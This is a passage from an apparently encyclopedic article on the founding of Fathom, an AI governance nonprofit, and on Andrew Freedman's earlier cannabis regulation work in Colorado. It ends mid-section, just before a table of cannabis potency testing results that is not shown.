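# The founding and early history of Fathom, Andrew Freedman's AI governance nonprofit

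## The launch of Fathom in 2024

Fathom is an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions a society uses to guide how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Its three founders launched it in San Francisco on July 23, 2024, and announced $25 million in funding the same day. Its legal name is Fathom AI Inc., and it is unrelated to the Fathom meeting note-taker listed by Y Combinator and to the property company Fathom Holdings.

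Fathom has since become known for proposing independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which its launch announcement did not mention. An IVO is a private, government-approved body that checks whether an AI developer or product meets set safety goals. Fathom's *Approach*, a page on its website in March 2026, describes the process. A government first sets the outcomes it wants on matters such as safety, privacy and accuracy. Accredited evaluators then compete to test products against those goals. A company whose product passes gains a selling point and some legal protection, such as a "rebuttable presumption of compliance", which means a court assumes the company met its obligations unless whoever is suing overturns that assumption with evidence. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that Fathom later co-sponsored SB 813, a California bill along these lines.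 By October 2026, Fathom was describing the bill as law.

Fathom is a 501(c)(3), a type of charity named after a section of the US tax code. It pays no income tax, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not back candidates for office and may lobby only within limits. A charity must either keep lobbying an insubstantial part of its work or opt into a spending cap that rises with its budget, up to $1 million a year. These limits constrain a group that wants new legislation, as Fathom does, and it has a second organization to deal with them. According to Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofit tax filings, any lobbying goes through Meridian Governance, Inc., a separate 501(c)(6). That category is for trade associations, which are not subject to the lobbying limits on charities. Fathom reported no lobbying in 2024.

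### The founders and the start of work

Fathom (2024) named three founders in its launch release. Blake Pierson, the chief executive, was an entrepreneur who had spent more than a decade building technology products in Silicon Valley. Andrew Freedman, the chief strategic officer, had worked in coalition building for over 15 years and had been Colorado's first director of marijuana coordination. Julie Crabill, the chief communications officer, had worked for two decades on branding, reputation and community building, mostly for technology companies or causes. Fathom said the three could bridge Washington, Silicon Valley and the rest of the country.

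The biographies name no former employer except the state of Colorado, and they describe Freedman's last job only as a partnership at "a top 10 D.C. government affairs firm". The firm was Forbes Tate Partners, according to *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), a podcast notice from the Washington think tank CSIS. None of the three came from AI research. Fathom looked to its advisers for that expertise, including Andy Hickl, chief technology officer of the Allen Institute.

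A fourth person is now called a founder of Fathom. In June 2026, the team page on its website listed Freedman as chief executive and Bri Treece as co-founder and president, but did not list Pierson or Crabill. The launch release does not mention Treece. She had previously been chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, according to *Bri Treece*, a profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

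Work had begun some months before the announcement. Pierson said in the release that the team had spent "the last three months" meeting civic, business, technology and policy leaders, running focus groups and polling the public, which puts the start in about late April 2024. Freedman gave weaker evidence for a spring start in *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode of July 22, 2025, when he said that Fathom had "started just over a year ago". The public launch was then one day short of its first anniversary, so he seems to have been counting from something earlier, though he may have been speaking loosely.

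The legal entity may be older still. Cause IQ gives 2024 as the year of formation, but its update log includes a Form 990-N for fiscal year 2023. Charities can file this short electronic notice if their receipts are normally $50,000 a year or less. If the log is right, the corporation existed by the end of 2023 and had little or no money.

Explaining why Fathom was founded, Freedman told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that AI was going to "break a lot of things", including governance, and that society would have to work out how to put them back together. Technology companies had largely made technology policy themselves, and he thought AI was too broad a subject for that. He wanted an organization that would draw ideas from the public and then help to build them, which he thought a think tank alone would not do. In an anniversary note on its website, Fathom wrote more vaguely that "a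 small group of policy and technical experts came together" because the world was unprepared.

### The first poll

The main content of the launch, apart from the money, was an opinion poll. FTP Insights, a polling firm, surveyed 1,515 registered voters online from July 1 to 5, 2024, and two pollsters from opposite parties served as partners: Molly Murphy of Impact Research, a Democratic firm, and Patrick Ruffini of Echelon Insights, a Republican one. In its summary of the results, Fathom (2024) put the margin of error at 2.52 percentage points either way. (In the press release Fathom attributed one of the findings to "likely voters", a narrower group. The summary has the fuller account of the method and is probably right.)

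Voters were split on AI, with 32% saying they were excited about it, 29% concerned, and 35% both in equal measure. Their views differed more by age than by party. Their most common worry was misinformation and deepfakes (85%), followed by AI making decisions without human oversight (82%). Fewer worried about losing an AI race to China (65%) or about government stifling innovation (55%).

Fathom took its headline from the questions on who should act. Sixty-six percent of voters said that the federal government had a role in developing guardrails for AI, including 72% of Democrats, 64% of independents and 60% of Republicans. Only 20% wanted it to stay out of the way. Yet 57% did not trust the federal government to govern AI properly, and 83% were concerned that it lacked the expertise. Voters split 50% to 47% on whether AI companies could develop proper guardrails themselves, which is a tie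 with a sample of this size. The most trusted option was a public-private coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts, which 65% said they would trust, compared with 50% for the companies, 45% for the federal government and 39% for elected officials in Washington.

The 65% figure calls for more caution than the other results because Fathom later promoted a public-private model of its own. It still shows that American voters in July 2024 were warier of each institution acting alone than of a mixture. The lead of 15 points over the companies and 20 over the federal government is far too large to be sampling error, and Fathom reported that the result held across parties and all major demographic groups.

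It is doubtful that much more can be concluded from the number. The coalition was hypothetical, with no members, record or price, and respondents were comparing it with a Congress and an industry they already knew. Someone who trusted only scholars or only companies could say yes because the coalition included that group. The percentages add up to far more than 100, so respondents must have rated each body separately, and choosing the coalition did not mean rejecting the government. The guardrails question has a similar but milder weakness. If the summary follows the original wording, the alternative to a federal role was to let Silicon Valley decide, which is not an attractive option for voters of either party.

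A coalition also differs from an IVO. The coalition would include companies, while an IVO is supposed to be independent of the companies it checks, and those that pass get an advantage in court. A voter could easily like the coalition and object to IVOs, and the summary includes no results on legal protection for AI companies.

Fathom has conceded much of this in general terms. Freedman wrote in the 2024 summary that polling was an "important, but limited, tool" and promised to combine it with focus groups and interviews. Fathom's *New Poll*, the 2026 announcement of a later survey, went further and described standard opinion polling as prone to "easy agreement on abstract principles", a criticism that fits Fathom's own first poll fairly well. Fathom included explicit trade-offs in the later survey's questions, asking, for example, about verification "even if it slows innovation".

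Some of Fathom's claims also went further than its survey figures supported. In the launch release, Freedman said that a vast majority wanted government to play a crucial role and that "an even greater majority" doubted it could. In the survey, 66% wanted government to play that role, while 57% expressed doubt when asked directly about trust. His remark holds only for the separate questions about expertise and speed. In the editorial note to its 2026 report *AI Governance*, Fathom described its first survey as showing "little confidence in government or industry", although half of the July respondents had trusted the companies.

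On the podcast, Freedman described a more modest and more believable role for the polling. He said that surveys and meetings showed near-universal agreement that AI needed governance, but also doubts about both heavy top-down rules and leaving matters to the AI laboratories. Fathom then looked for a third approach and found it in the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and the policy writer Dean Ball. By this account, the poll gave Fathom a reason to start the search, so it cannot count as public support for the approach Fathom found.

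In September 2024, Fathom surveyed a larger sample of 2,558 registered voters and reported bipartisan support for balancing innovation with guardrails (Fathom, 2024). Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on another survey in fall 2025, reported that positive feeling about AI had risen modestly while most Americans remained ambivalent.

### The $25 million and its donors

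Fathom announced that it was launching with $25 million "dedicated to its efforts". It did not say who had given the money, over how many years, or whether Fathom had already received it.

The tax data account for about half of the $25 million. For 2024, Cause IQ records revenue of $12,128,490, all but about $1,200 of it from grants and contributions, and expenses of $5,832,833. Fathom ended the year with $7,275,611 in assets. The gap between $12.1 million and $25 million has several innocent explanations. Under standard US accounting, a charity records a firm pledge in full in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash comes later, so the remainder may have been conditional on later events. Donors may also have promised some of it to Meridian Governance, or given some before 2024, although the very small 2023 filing makes the last unlikely. The available figures do not show which explanation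 is right. The same return lists no employees in 2024, which is odd for an organization with three executives whose roles sound full-time. Fathom may have paid its people as contractors or through another company.

Fathom also made grants. The grants site Kindora lists eight, totaling $1,557,500, or more than a quarter of the year's spending. The largest was $1 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for its AI program, followed by $300,000 to the Aspen Institute for its digital policy arm. Smaller grants went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and to a democracy research group at Harvard, both of which have leaders among Fathom's affiliates in 2026. Others went to a film festival and a dinner for entertainment industry leaders. Kindora dates the grants to 2025, but its revenue, expense and asset totals are the same as Cause IQ's for 2024, and the three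 largest grants also match, so the grants were almost certainly made in 2024.

Fathom's launch release, tax data and website do not list any donors. The full published tax return probably does not either, since the law lets public charities withhold their contributors' names from it.

By March 2026, Fathom described itself on its website as "funded by philanthropists" and ruled out donations from corporations, including frontier AI laboratories and the FAANG companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), and from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". The 2024 release contains no such rule, so it is unclear whether the policy covered the first $25 million. If Fathom follows this rule, it prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, an AI company paying for the design of its own oversight. A less direct conflict remains possible because the wording does not exclude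 gifts from individuals who made a fortune at an AI company or still hold shares in one. Without donors' names, outsiders cannot verify that the money is independent.

### The mission statement

Fathom has rewritten its statement of purpose several times as it moved from listening to the public to working on legislation. In July 2024 it wanted a successful transition to a world with AI and said that everyone, "from businesses and NGOs to everyday people", should have a say in what that world looked like. It saw its own task as turning the public's ambitions into practical steps. In January 2025, when announcing a fellowship program, Fathom (2025) still described its purpose as helping "all of society" make the transition. By April, CSIS was describing the mission as finding, building and scaling solutions. Fathom (2025) used the same three verbs that October in a release on new staff.

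| Date | Core of the wording |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | "wants to see society successfully transition to a world with AI" |
| October 2025 | "finds, builds, and scales the solutions needed for our transition" |
| March 2026 | "find, build, and scale solutions that foster public trust in AI", while unleashing "American innovation" |
| June 2026 | "build a global architecture that helps society navigate the transition", through "trust, safety, and innovation" |
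| October 2026 | "co-design an AI future that works for all" |

The largest change came between the first two rows. At launch, Fathom was a go-between that would gather opinion and turn it into a roadmap. By October 2025 it had a product, and the same release credited it with "pioneering AI governance models". Fathom still wrote there that the transition must follow the values of all people and "not just technologists", but the public's voice was now a principle guiding the work rather than most of the work itself.

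The later edits are more about audience. The October 2025 release mentioned American innovation in the description below the main line, and in March 2026 it moved into the mission itself. The version in the tax data is nearly identical to the March one but specifies "governance solutions", as does Fathom's newsletter, *The Architecture of AI Governance*. Dropping the word "governance" let the mission cover the other subjects on the March page, such as jobs and education. In June, "global architecture", a phrase from further down the March page, replaced the reference to America, and the mission included safety for the first time. The October 2026 wording is the broadest, and on its own it could describe almost any organization in the field.

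## Andrew Freedman's cannabis work before Fathom

Fathom wrote in its launch biography of Freedman that he had "implemented the first-in-the-world cannabis regulatory system in Colorado". "Implemented" is a fair description, but other people designed the system, and sales had begun by about the time he arrived.

On November 6, 2012, about 55% of Colorado's voters approved Amendment 64, which legalized recreational marijuana under the state constitution. Washington State voted the same way that day, but Colorado's shops opened first. John Hudak, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., wrote the main account of what followed, *Colorado's Rollout of Legal Marijuana Is Succeeding* (2014). The amendment's drafters worried that the state would delay, and Governor John Hickenlooper had opposed the measure, so they wrote deadlines into it. The Department of Revenue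 had until July 1, 2013 to adopt rules.

Hickenlooper accepted the result and in December 2012 set up a 34-member task force that included campaigners for the amendment and opponents from medicine and the police. His chief legal counsel, Jack Finlaw, co-chaired it with Barbara Brohl, the head of the Department of Revenue. The task force delivered a report of nearly 200 pages in March 2013, and the legislature adopted many of its recommendations that spring. The legislature also created a Marijuana Enforcement Division under Lewis Koski, who developed the detailed rules with Ron Kammerzell, the department's senior director of enforcement. The rules required barcode tracking of every commercial plant from seed to sale and cameras in shops and growing facilities, and at first allowed only companies already in the medical marijuana trade to take part.

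Freedman was chief of staff to the lieutenant governor, Joseph Garcia, until July 2013, and then ran Colorado Commits to Kids, an unsuccessful ballot campaign to raise taxes for schools. Hickenlooper hired him as director of marijuana coordination in January 2014, according to the governor's announcement, reprinted in I-70 Scout's *Colorado's Director of Marijuana Coordination Andrew Freedman*. Hudak and No Joe Schmo's *The Marijuana Czar of Colorado* (2016), an interview with Freedman, put the hiring in February. By either account, he was hired after shops opened on January 1.

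Some later accounts move Freedman's appointment back to 2013, when the agencies were still writing the first rules. *Rule-Making for Adult-Use Marijuana Policy Implementation* (2017), which his consulting firm, Freedman & Koski, submitted to the state of Maine, does so and also lists "Created first adult-use regulatory system" among the firm's skills. That claim is reasonable for Koski, by then Freedman's business partner, but too strong for Freedman. Fathom's wording is also too broad, because Colorado had been regulating medical marijuana since 2010, though rather badly. More accurately, Freedman coordinated the rollout of the world's first regulated recreational market from early 2014.

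### The coordinator's post

Marijuana policy involved revenue, public health, agriculture, transport and policing, and Hickenlooper wanted one person to keep the departments talking to each other. Freedman held policy meetings with the governor's staff twice a month and dealt with the press, the federal government and other states. His authority came from speaking for the governor. Newspapers called him the "marijuana czar", a title he disliked. He told Governing for a 2017 profile, *For This Pot Guy, States Are His Biggest Customers*, that policy czars usually lack authority.

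Freedman knew almost nothing about marijuana and had never seen a growing facility before he took the job. The governor's chief of staff recruited him anyway, saying the state needed someone people saw as neutral on legalization. That October, Hickenlooper called voters "reckless" for legalizing marijuana without all the data. Moments later, according to The Durango Herald's *Governor's pot chief reaches out to industry* (2014), Freedman was on the phone with a consultant for the marijuana industry's trade group, making sure the two sides were still talking.

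### Edibles, home-growing and missing data

The first serious trouble came from edibles, foods containing THC, the main intoxicating compound in marijuana. A smoker feels the effect quickly, but someone who eats a marijuana brownie may wait 30 to 60 minutes, decide it isn't working and eat more. Large portions made this worse. Hudak watched a shop assistant correctly explain that one brownie contained six servings, and wondered who would eat only a sixth of it. Labels were also unreliable. When the *Denver Post* tested products labeled as containing 100 milligrams of THC, some had less than half a milligram and others had nearly one and a half times the stated amount.

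Children and adults ended up in emergency rooms. Out-of-state visitors were at particular risk, partly because state rules barred them from smoking in parks or hotel rooms, which made edibles the obvious choice for the least experienced customers.

Koski and Kammerzell convened a working group on potency and serving size in April 2014, and the legislature passed two laws on edibles the next month. By 2017 the state required makers to divide chocolate bars into squares containing 10 milligrams of THC each and to print a diamond-shaped THC symbol on packaging. It had also banned gummies shaped like fruit, animals or people. In Westword's *Andrew Freedman on Legalization and His Time as Colorado's Marijuana Czar*, Freedman said that manufacturers had to destroy equipment they had just spent millions of dollars on. He thought they accepted this because they had taken part in the decision, although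 this is his account rather than the manufacturers'.

Public education also came late. The state planned to fund its campaigns against driving high and using marijuana during pregnancy with taxes on recreational sales, so the money wasn't available until eight months after those sales began. Freedman's office reported more than $63 million in marijuana taxes for 2014 (Colorado Office of Marijuana Coordination, 2015), so an advance from the general budget could presumably have covered the gap. Freedman later said that the campaigns should have started before the shops opened.

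Home-growing took him much longer. Amendment 64 lets each adult grow six plants, but under separate medical rules a patient with a doctor's note could grow up to 99 or have a caregiver grow them. No other state allowed more than 16. Criminal groups used the medical limit as cover, growing large crops at private homes and shipping them to states where marijuana was illegal. Police and the licensed industry were already complaining about home-growers when Hudak interviewed them in 2014. Four attempts to tighten the law failed because patients and caregivers fought anything that would restrict legitimate growing.

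Freedman called the issue his "white whale" and stayed on part time in early 2017 to pursue it. That spring, after four defeats, the legislature voted unanimously to cut the limit to 12 plants, let local governments grant individual exemptions, and give local police $6 million a year to shut down illegal growers. That vote is the clearest success of his time in the post, though it is not evidence that the law worked. In July 2017, Freedman & Koski told Maine that the plan would "significantly cripple, if not eliminate" the illegal market, but the law had been signed only weeks earlier, too recently for anyone to have evidence of that.

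Freedman could not fix the lack of baseline data afterwards. Before legalization, Colorado's schools recorded drug suspensions without specifying the drug. When the state began to collect better figures, marijuana accounted for roughly two-thirds of these suspensions, but there was no earlier figure to compare this with. Arrests for impaired driving were also hard to compare, because the state introduced a legal limit for THC in the blood and trained more officers to spot impaired drivers at about the time it legalized marijuana. Arrests would probably have risen even if driving habits had stayed the same.

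Freedman & Koski's figures show the limits of the available data. Among drivers in fatal crashes in Colorado, the share who tested positive for THC rose from 11% in 2013 to 18% in 2015. But the firm pointed out that a positive test can come from inactive residue and does not prove impairment. Freedman advised other states to collect a full year of data before the first sale.

### How others judged the rollout

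The praise that Freedman's biographers quote most often comes from Hudak's study. Brookings and the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group, published it on July 31, 2014, seven months after the first sales and about six months after Freedman started. Hudak spent a week in Denver interviewing officials, business people, and supporters and opponents of legalization. He concluded that the rollout had been "largely successful" but that it was too early to judge the policy. He distinguished the two by observing that a government could release every federal prisoner without an administrative error and still have a disastrous policy.

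Hudak gave most of the credit to the governor, the task force and the reorganized enforcement division. Freedman appears in a short passage on coordination within the governor's office. In an accompanying interview, the Brookings Institution's *Colorado's Marijuana Legalization Rollout is a Success*, Hudak was more positive about Freedman's post, saying there had been "a real need for a coordinator". He also faulted the state for taxing recreational marijuana much more heavily than medical marijuana, which gave people with no real medical need little reason to leave the medical system, and said the number of registered patients had gone up.

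Hudak and Freedman spoke at the same Brookings Institution (2016) event on the marijuana industry in June 2016, and Hudak joined Freedman's new consulting firm in January 2017. *Governing* called him its third founding partner, while MJBizDaily's *Another cannabis regulator moves to the private sector* (2017) called him its senior adviser. There is little reason to think that a future business interest shaped Hudak's study, which came two and a half years earlier and bluntly criticized the state's work on edibles. More awkwardly, a 2022 biography on Newsweek's contributor page, *Andrew Freedman*, attributes the study's praise to "the Brookings Institution" without mentioning that Hudak had since become Freedman's partner. Brookings says that its publications represent only their authors' views.

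Smart Approaches to Marijuana (2016), a group that campaigns against legalization, saw the same years differently. It wrote that public use had increased conspicuously in Colorado and Washington and that the new industry had "a powerful lobby to fight any sensible regulation". The group published this about a week before several other states voted on legalization, and it had an interest in the outcome. Freedman's comments to *Westword* give some support to its point about lobbying. He said that the industry had consolidated and "found their political voice", and that rules became harder to change once companies had invested on the basis of them.

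Beau Kilmer, a drug policy researcher at the RAND Corporation with no stake in the firm, was more cautious than either side. "We still don't know the best way to regulate and tax marijuana," he told *Governing* in 2017. Freedman called Colorado "version 1.0" and conceded that officials had not talked enough about social equity, which in this field mostly means giving the communities hit hardest by drug arrests a share in the legal business. He also disliked spending marijuana taxes on school buildings. The roughly $40 million a year was tiny compared with the $2.8 billion the schools needed, and he feared that voters would think marijuana had solved the problem and refuse other taxes. He had run the losing campaign for a school tax in 2013. Overall, Colorado probably built a working market quickly and corrected several mistakes, but the market's effects on health and safety remained largely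 unknown.

### Freedman & Koski

Hickenlooper had always meant the coordinator's office to be temporary, and in November 2016 he asked the legislature to close it by June 2017. Freedman announced his consulting firm on January 5, 2017. (*Andrew Freedman*, a conference biography, gives the date as January 2016, but he was still working full time for the state then.) Koski left the Department of Revenue a few days after the announcement.

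The Cannabist (2017) reported that before Freedman and Koski left, at least three prominent Colorado regulators had gone to consult for the industry within about three months of the first sales. It also quoted a watchdog's warning that agencies can become ineffective if their staff can earn more in the private sector. Freedman and Koski responded by working for governments and refusing clients that grew or sold marijuana. They also declined to take a position on legalization or say how they had voted on Amendment 64.

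Freedman estimated that the rule cost the partners around $2.5 million in contracts. *Governing*'s reporter watched them turn down a man who had gone to elementary school with Freedman and wanted him on the board of a marijuana products company. But the rule covered only licensed marijuana businesses. The firm did work for "ancillary" companies, which serve the industry without handling the drug, and in *Andrew Freedman* (2018), a biography for the OPHA Fall Forum, it said its clients included "private businesses".

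Within five months the firm had contracts with Florida, Ohio and Los Angeles County. Rhode Island later hired it to help with a possible recreational market and to update its medical program. Freedman called this work "boring, technical nerdy stuff" in Cannabis Business Times' *Rhode Island Enlists Former Colorado Marijuana Czar to Help Implement Legal Cannabis*. In 2021, Boulder Weekly's *Getting legalization 'right'* credited him with helping 17 other state governments. Freedman told Congress in 2022 that he had advised "nearly 20 governments", and his examples included counties and cities, so 17 states is probably too many.

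Freedman later became a general partner at Caldwell Capital, a venture capital firm that "funds and advises entrepreneurs within the cannabis industry", according to MJBizCon's *Andrew Freedman*. This was not improper for a former official some time after leaving office, but it meant he no longer followed his earlier firm's policy of refusing industry money. He then moved to Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington government affairs firm, which hired him as it was expanding its cannabis practice, The Hill's *Lobbying world* reported.

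### The cannabis coalition

In March 2021 Freedman, as its executive director, became the public face of the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation (CPEAR), which set out to shape federal marijuana law. CSIS later said he had led Forbes Tate's coalition work in "emerging regulatory sectors", which may well refer to this group. In its launch release, *New Coalition*, CPEAR described itself as a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to a charity like Fathom.

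Large companies from outside the marijuana trade paid for it. MJBizDaily's *New marijuana group, including tobacco and alcohol firms, pushes for reform* (2021) listed the founding members:

| Member | Interest |
|---|---|
| Altria Client Services | Part of the group that makes Marlboro; Altria had invested in the Canadian marijuana producer Cronos |
| Constellation Brands | Alcohol; had put nearly $4 billion into Canopy Growth, another Canadian producer |
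| Molson Coors | Beer; already selling cannabis drinks |
| Brink's | Security |
| National Association of Convenience Stores; Convenience Distribution Association | Retail and distribution |
| Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers | Insurance |

*Boulder Weekly* reported that members funded the coalition's research, advocacy and education campaigns, but gave no amounts. Reynolds, the tobacco company owned by British American Tobacco, was also a member at some point, according to Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry. CPEAR also had a panel of outside advisers from research, public health and minority business, including Hudak.

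Advocates of legalization criticized the coalition almost immediately. Kassandra Frederique, who led the Drug Policy Alliance, said its backers had an "abysmal track record of using predatory tactics to sell their products", in a statement carried by Cannabis Law Report's *Good to see such vocal pushback from the get go*. Alcohol Justice (2021), a group critical of the drinks industry, objected that the companies both funded and oversaw CPEAR. Erik Altieri of NORML, the oldest of the big marijuana reform groups, thought corporate involvement was inevitable and not bad in itself, but advised readers to take CPEAR's publications with a "heavy dose of salt and skepticism".

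Freedman replied that national companies with an interest in a future federal market had been missing from the discussion, and that the aim was "to get legalization right". A regulator needs to hear from the companies it will regulate, and Colorado's task force had included them. But companies funded CPEAR, whereas on the task force they had sat alongside opponents, under officials who answered to the governor.

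On November 15, 2022, Freedman testified for the coalition before a House subcommittee. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Developments in State Cannabis Laws and Bipartisan Cannabis Reforms* (2022), he argued that states should decide for themselves whether to legalize cannabis, while the federal government should provide "regulatory guardrails". He asked for a national minimum purchase age of 21, limits on advertising aimed at young people, and common standards for judging whether a driver is impaired. CPEAR also supported the States Reform Act, a Republican bill to end federal prohibition and regulate marijuana much like alcohol. Freedman's position had shifted somewhat from that of his consulting firm, which had advised governments after their voters had decided and had left it to others to argue for changing the law.

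Critics objected to his testifying. Marijuana Moment's *Advocates Urge Congress to Reject Alcohol Model for Marijuana Regulations* (2022) reported that campaigners had singled out CPEAR because of its ties to Altria and Molson Coors, and that the Parabola Center, which opposes corporate control of the marijuana market, complained that the group had not told the hearing whom it represented. The transcript of Freedman's opening statement largely supports this complaint. He said that the coalition's members included "regulated industries" but did not name tobacco or alcohol. The membership was public, but a listener who had not looked it up would have missed the most important fact about the witness, that his coalition included tobacco and alcohol companies.

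Public health groups could have supported most of his proposals, which did not call for weak rules. The critics were more worried about who would own the market. Companies that sell cigarettes and beer across the country have money and long experience with age checks and federal regulation, which small growers lack. A strict national system could therefore help Altria as well as protect teenagers.

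Freedman was still writing as CPEAR's executive director in March 2023, about a year before work began on Fathom. Fathom did not mention the coalition in its launch biography of him.

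## What Freedman carried from cannabis to AI

Freedman still cites Colorado when he explains how he would govern AI. The private verifiers that Fathom promotes, however, come from someone else's work.

### The lessons of Colorado

On the Cognitive Revolution podcast in July 2025, Freedman said that Colorado's system was strongest where it was "iterative". Officials had not foreseen the trouble with edibles, but they could change the rules once they saw it. He thought AI was even harder to predict, since guardrails might make no sense six months after they were written. He wanted independent experts to keep updating the standards.

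Edibles are a fair example, since Colorado changed its rules for them within months of the first sales. But legislators and state regulators made those changes, so the episode is better evidence that an attentive government can act quickly than that private experts should make the rules.

Other rules took much longer to change. The legislature needed five attempts to limit home-growing. According to ProPublica, 26 states and the District of Columbia require laboratory staff to collect the marijuana they test, while Colorado has let manufacturers choose their own samples. When a grower sued in 2025 to change this, lawyers for the state's Marijuana Enforcement Division called the idea "impracticable", and the division did not disclose that it was considering the change until January 2026. The division had also planned stricter contaminant testing for July 2026, but the new rules were still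 not in force in late September, according to *Colorado Marijuana Company Voluntarily Recalls Dozens of Contaminated Products* (Osher, 2026). Colorado seems to have revised its rules faster when people were turning up in emergency rooms than when the harm was harder to see.

Freedman's second complaint about top-down regulation is that "all ceilings become floors". A company hands the government's standard to its compliance department, which does what the standard requires without interfering with the people running the business. There is plenty of evidence for this in Colorado. Growers interviewed for Westword's *Smoke Alarm* said it was common to treat marijuana with methods such as ozone before testing, for fear that it would fail. One said that some companies treat everything and care little about how they grow it. In 2024 officials found two dozen violations of the testing rules, often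 by companies whose samples differed from what they sold. But private laboratories ran these tests, so moving the checking out of government does not stop companies from getting around it.

In a talk, *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, he also drew on Colorado's cannabis regulation to explain how to build unlikely coalitions for AI governance. The governor's task force had brought opponents together, but it finished its work before Freedman took the job. Boulder Weekly's *The captain of the ship* described him as working between groups that wanted to speed up legalization and groups that wanted to reverse it. *The Big Questions Facing Federal Cannabis Legalization*, a podcast notice from the law firm Perkins Coie, goes too far when it lists his work with stakeholders among Brookings' reasons for the state's success, because Hudak's Brookings study mostly credited other people.

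Freedman also learned coalition building elsewhere. CSIS noted that his 2013 school-tax campaign raised $11 million in three months, and he later ran coalitions at Forbes Tate. These precedents are mixed, since the school-tax campaign lost and critics distrusted the cannabis coalition's backers. Colorado's experience with cannabis supports the claim that opponents can agree on rules, as long as someone neutral is in charge.

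In an early article for Fathom, Freedman called federal AI legislation "unrealistic" and argued that states should act as "laboratories of democracy". Under his proposal, a state attorney general would license multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs, Fathom's first name for what it now calls IVOs. An AI company certified by an MRO would gain a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The article does not mention cannabis, but Colorado is an obvious and strong precedent, since the state built a market for a product that federal law banned.

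Acting alone caused problems for Colorado. Neighboring states tried to sue it over legalization, as Westword recalled in an interview with Freedman, and by 2022 he was pressing Congress to act, as Westword reported in *Colorado's First Marijuana Policy Czar Tells Feds to Hurry Up*. AI also crosses state lines, which legal marijuana is not allowed to do. Freedman answered on the podcast that negligence law is similar across the country, so proof of care in one state could help a company in another. That is plausible, but each state's courts would have to accept that proof.

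### Hadfield's regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private regulators to compete with each other does not follow from what Freedman says about Colorado. He told Labenz that "so much of the heart of this idea" came from Gillian Hadfield, who had worked on it long before Fathom existed. By her account, she began in the mid-2000s, when she concluded that lawmaking could not keep up with technology and global trade. She published a book on the subject in 2017.

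Her proposal starts from the difference between requiring a method and requiring a result. A government can order factories to install a particular scrubber, or it can limit their smokestack emissions and let each factory decide how to comply. In a regulatory market, independent firms compete to find the best way to meet the limit, and each factory hires one of them.

Hadfield applied this to AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, described a system that works as follows:

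1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the methods open.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, once they show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and enforces them. For self-driving cars, it might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous behavior.
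5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a license. For drones with facial recognition, officials might try to break into the software themselves.

The system relies on companies choosing regulators by cost and efficiency. In theory, they cannot choose one for its leniency, because every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcomes. Clark and Hadfield hoped regulators' fees would draw money and engineers into regulation, and suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team might one day become a regulatory start-up.

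Fathom changed an important part of Clark and Hadfield's proposal, which would have required every company to hire a regulator. Fathom proposed a voluntary system that offers legal protection as the reward for taking part. Hadfield defended the change on the podcast, saying that too few verifiers exist for a government to make everyone use one, and that the legal benefit is meant to create demand. The drawback is that a company that dislikes every verifier's standards can stay out.

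Freedman also credited Dean Ball, who set out his own proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Private governance" was also Fathom's early name for its approach. In his acknowledgements, Ball named Fathom as one of his three institutional homes and thanked Pierson, Freedman and Treece. Fathom pointed readers to Ball's writing alongside its own proposal in *The Dynamist Podcast*, a page promoting an interview with Freedman. Ball therefore developed at least some of his thinking while working with Fathom, so it is hard to say how much of it he brought with him. It is easier to judge whether Hadfield drew on Fathom, because her paper with Clark came out more than four years before the launch.

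### Underwriters Laboratories

Freedman's favorite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the company behind the UL mark on household electrical goods. As he tells it, the organizers of a late 19th-century world's fair feared fire and brought in independent experts to inspect the exhibits. The inspectors found other customers, buyers came to look for their mark, and about a century later governments began to write it into law.

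He concludes from this that private inspectors can earn public trust, but that with AI "we don't have 100 years to wait". He also doubts that AI verifiers would serve the public if governments left them to develop on their own, because their customers would be the AI laboratories, which mostly want legal cover. He therefore wants government to set the goals and hold the verifiers accountable from the start.

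Hadfield drew a closer parallel with medical devices. About five countries, including the United States and Canada, share a list of approved certifiers, and a manufacturer that passes an audit by one of them can sell in all of those countries. Like IVOs, these certifiers are private bodies on a list that governments control.

The UL comparison works best where buyers want a strict inspector. Someone buying a toaster does not want it to catch fire, so a manufacturer gains from a mark that is hard to get. Cannabis, Freedman's old field, also has private testers, but its buyers' preferences favor lenient testing.

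### Private laboratories in the cannabis market

In Colorado, state-licensed private laboratories test marijuana for potency and contaminants. The producer picks the laboratory and pays the fee. Stronger marijuana sells for more, and a photographer who works with growers told *Westword* that dispensaries won't buy flower, the smokable part of the plant, with less than 20% THC. A laboratory that reports high numbers can therefore expect more business. MMJDaily reported that, according to Colorado testing companies, growers choose laboratories based on their results, a practice known in the trade as "lab shopping".

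Several teams have compared Colorado's labels with what is in the package. Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, published the first peer-reviewed study of this kind. University of Colorado Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted?* (2025) describes a much larger one, and MJBizDaily's *THC potency inflated in most Colorado marijuana flower, study shows* (2025) gives its averages. Limbacher, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial cannabis product testing*, included edibles as well. Their results for flower were:

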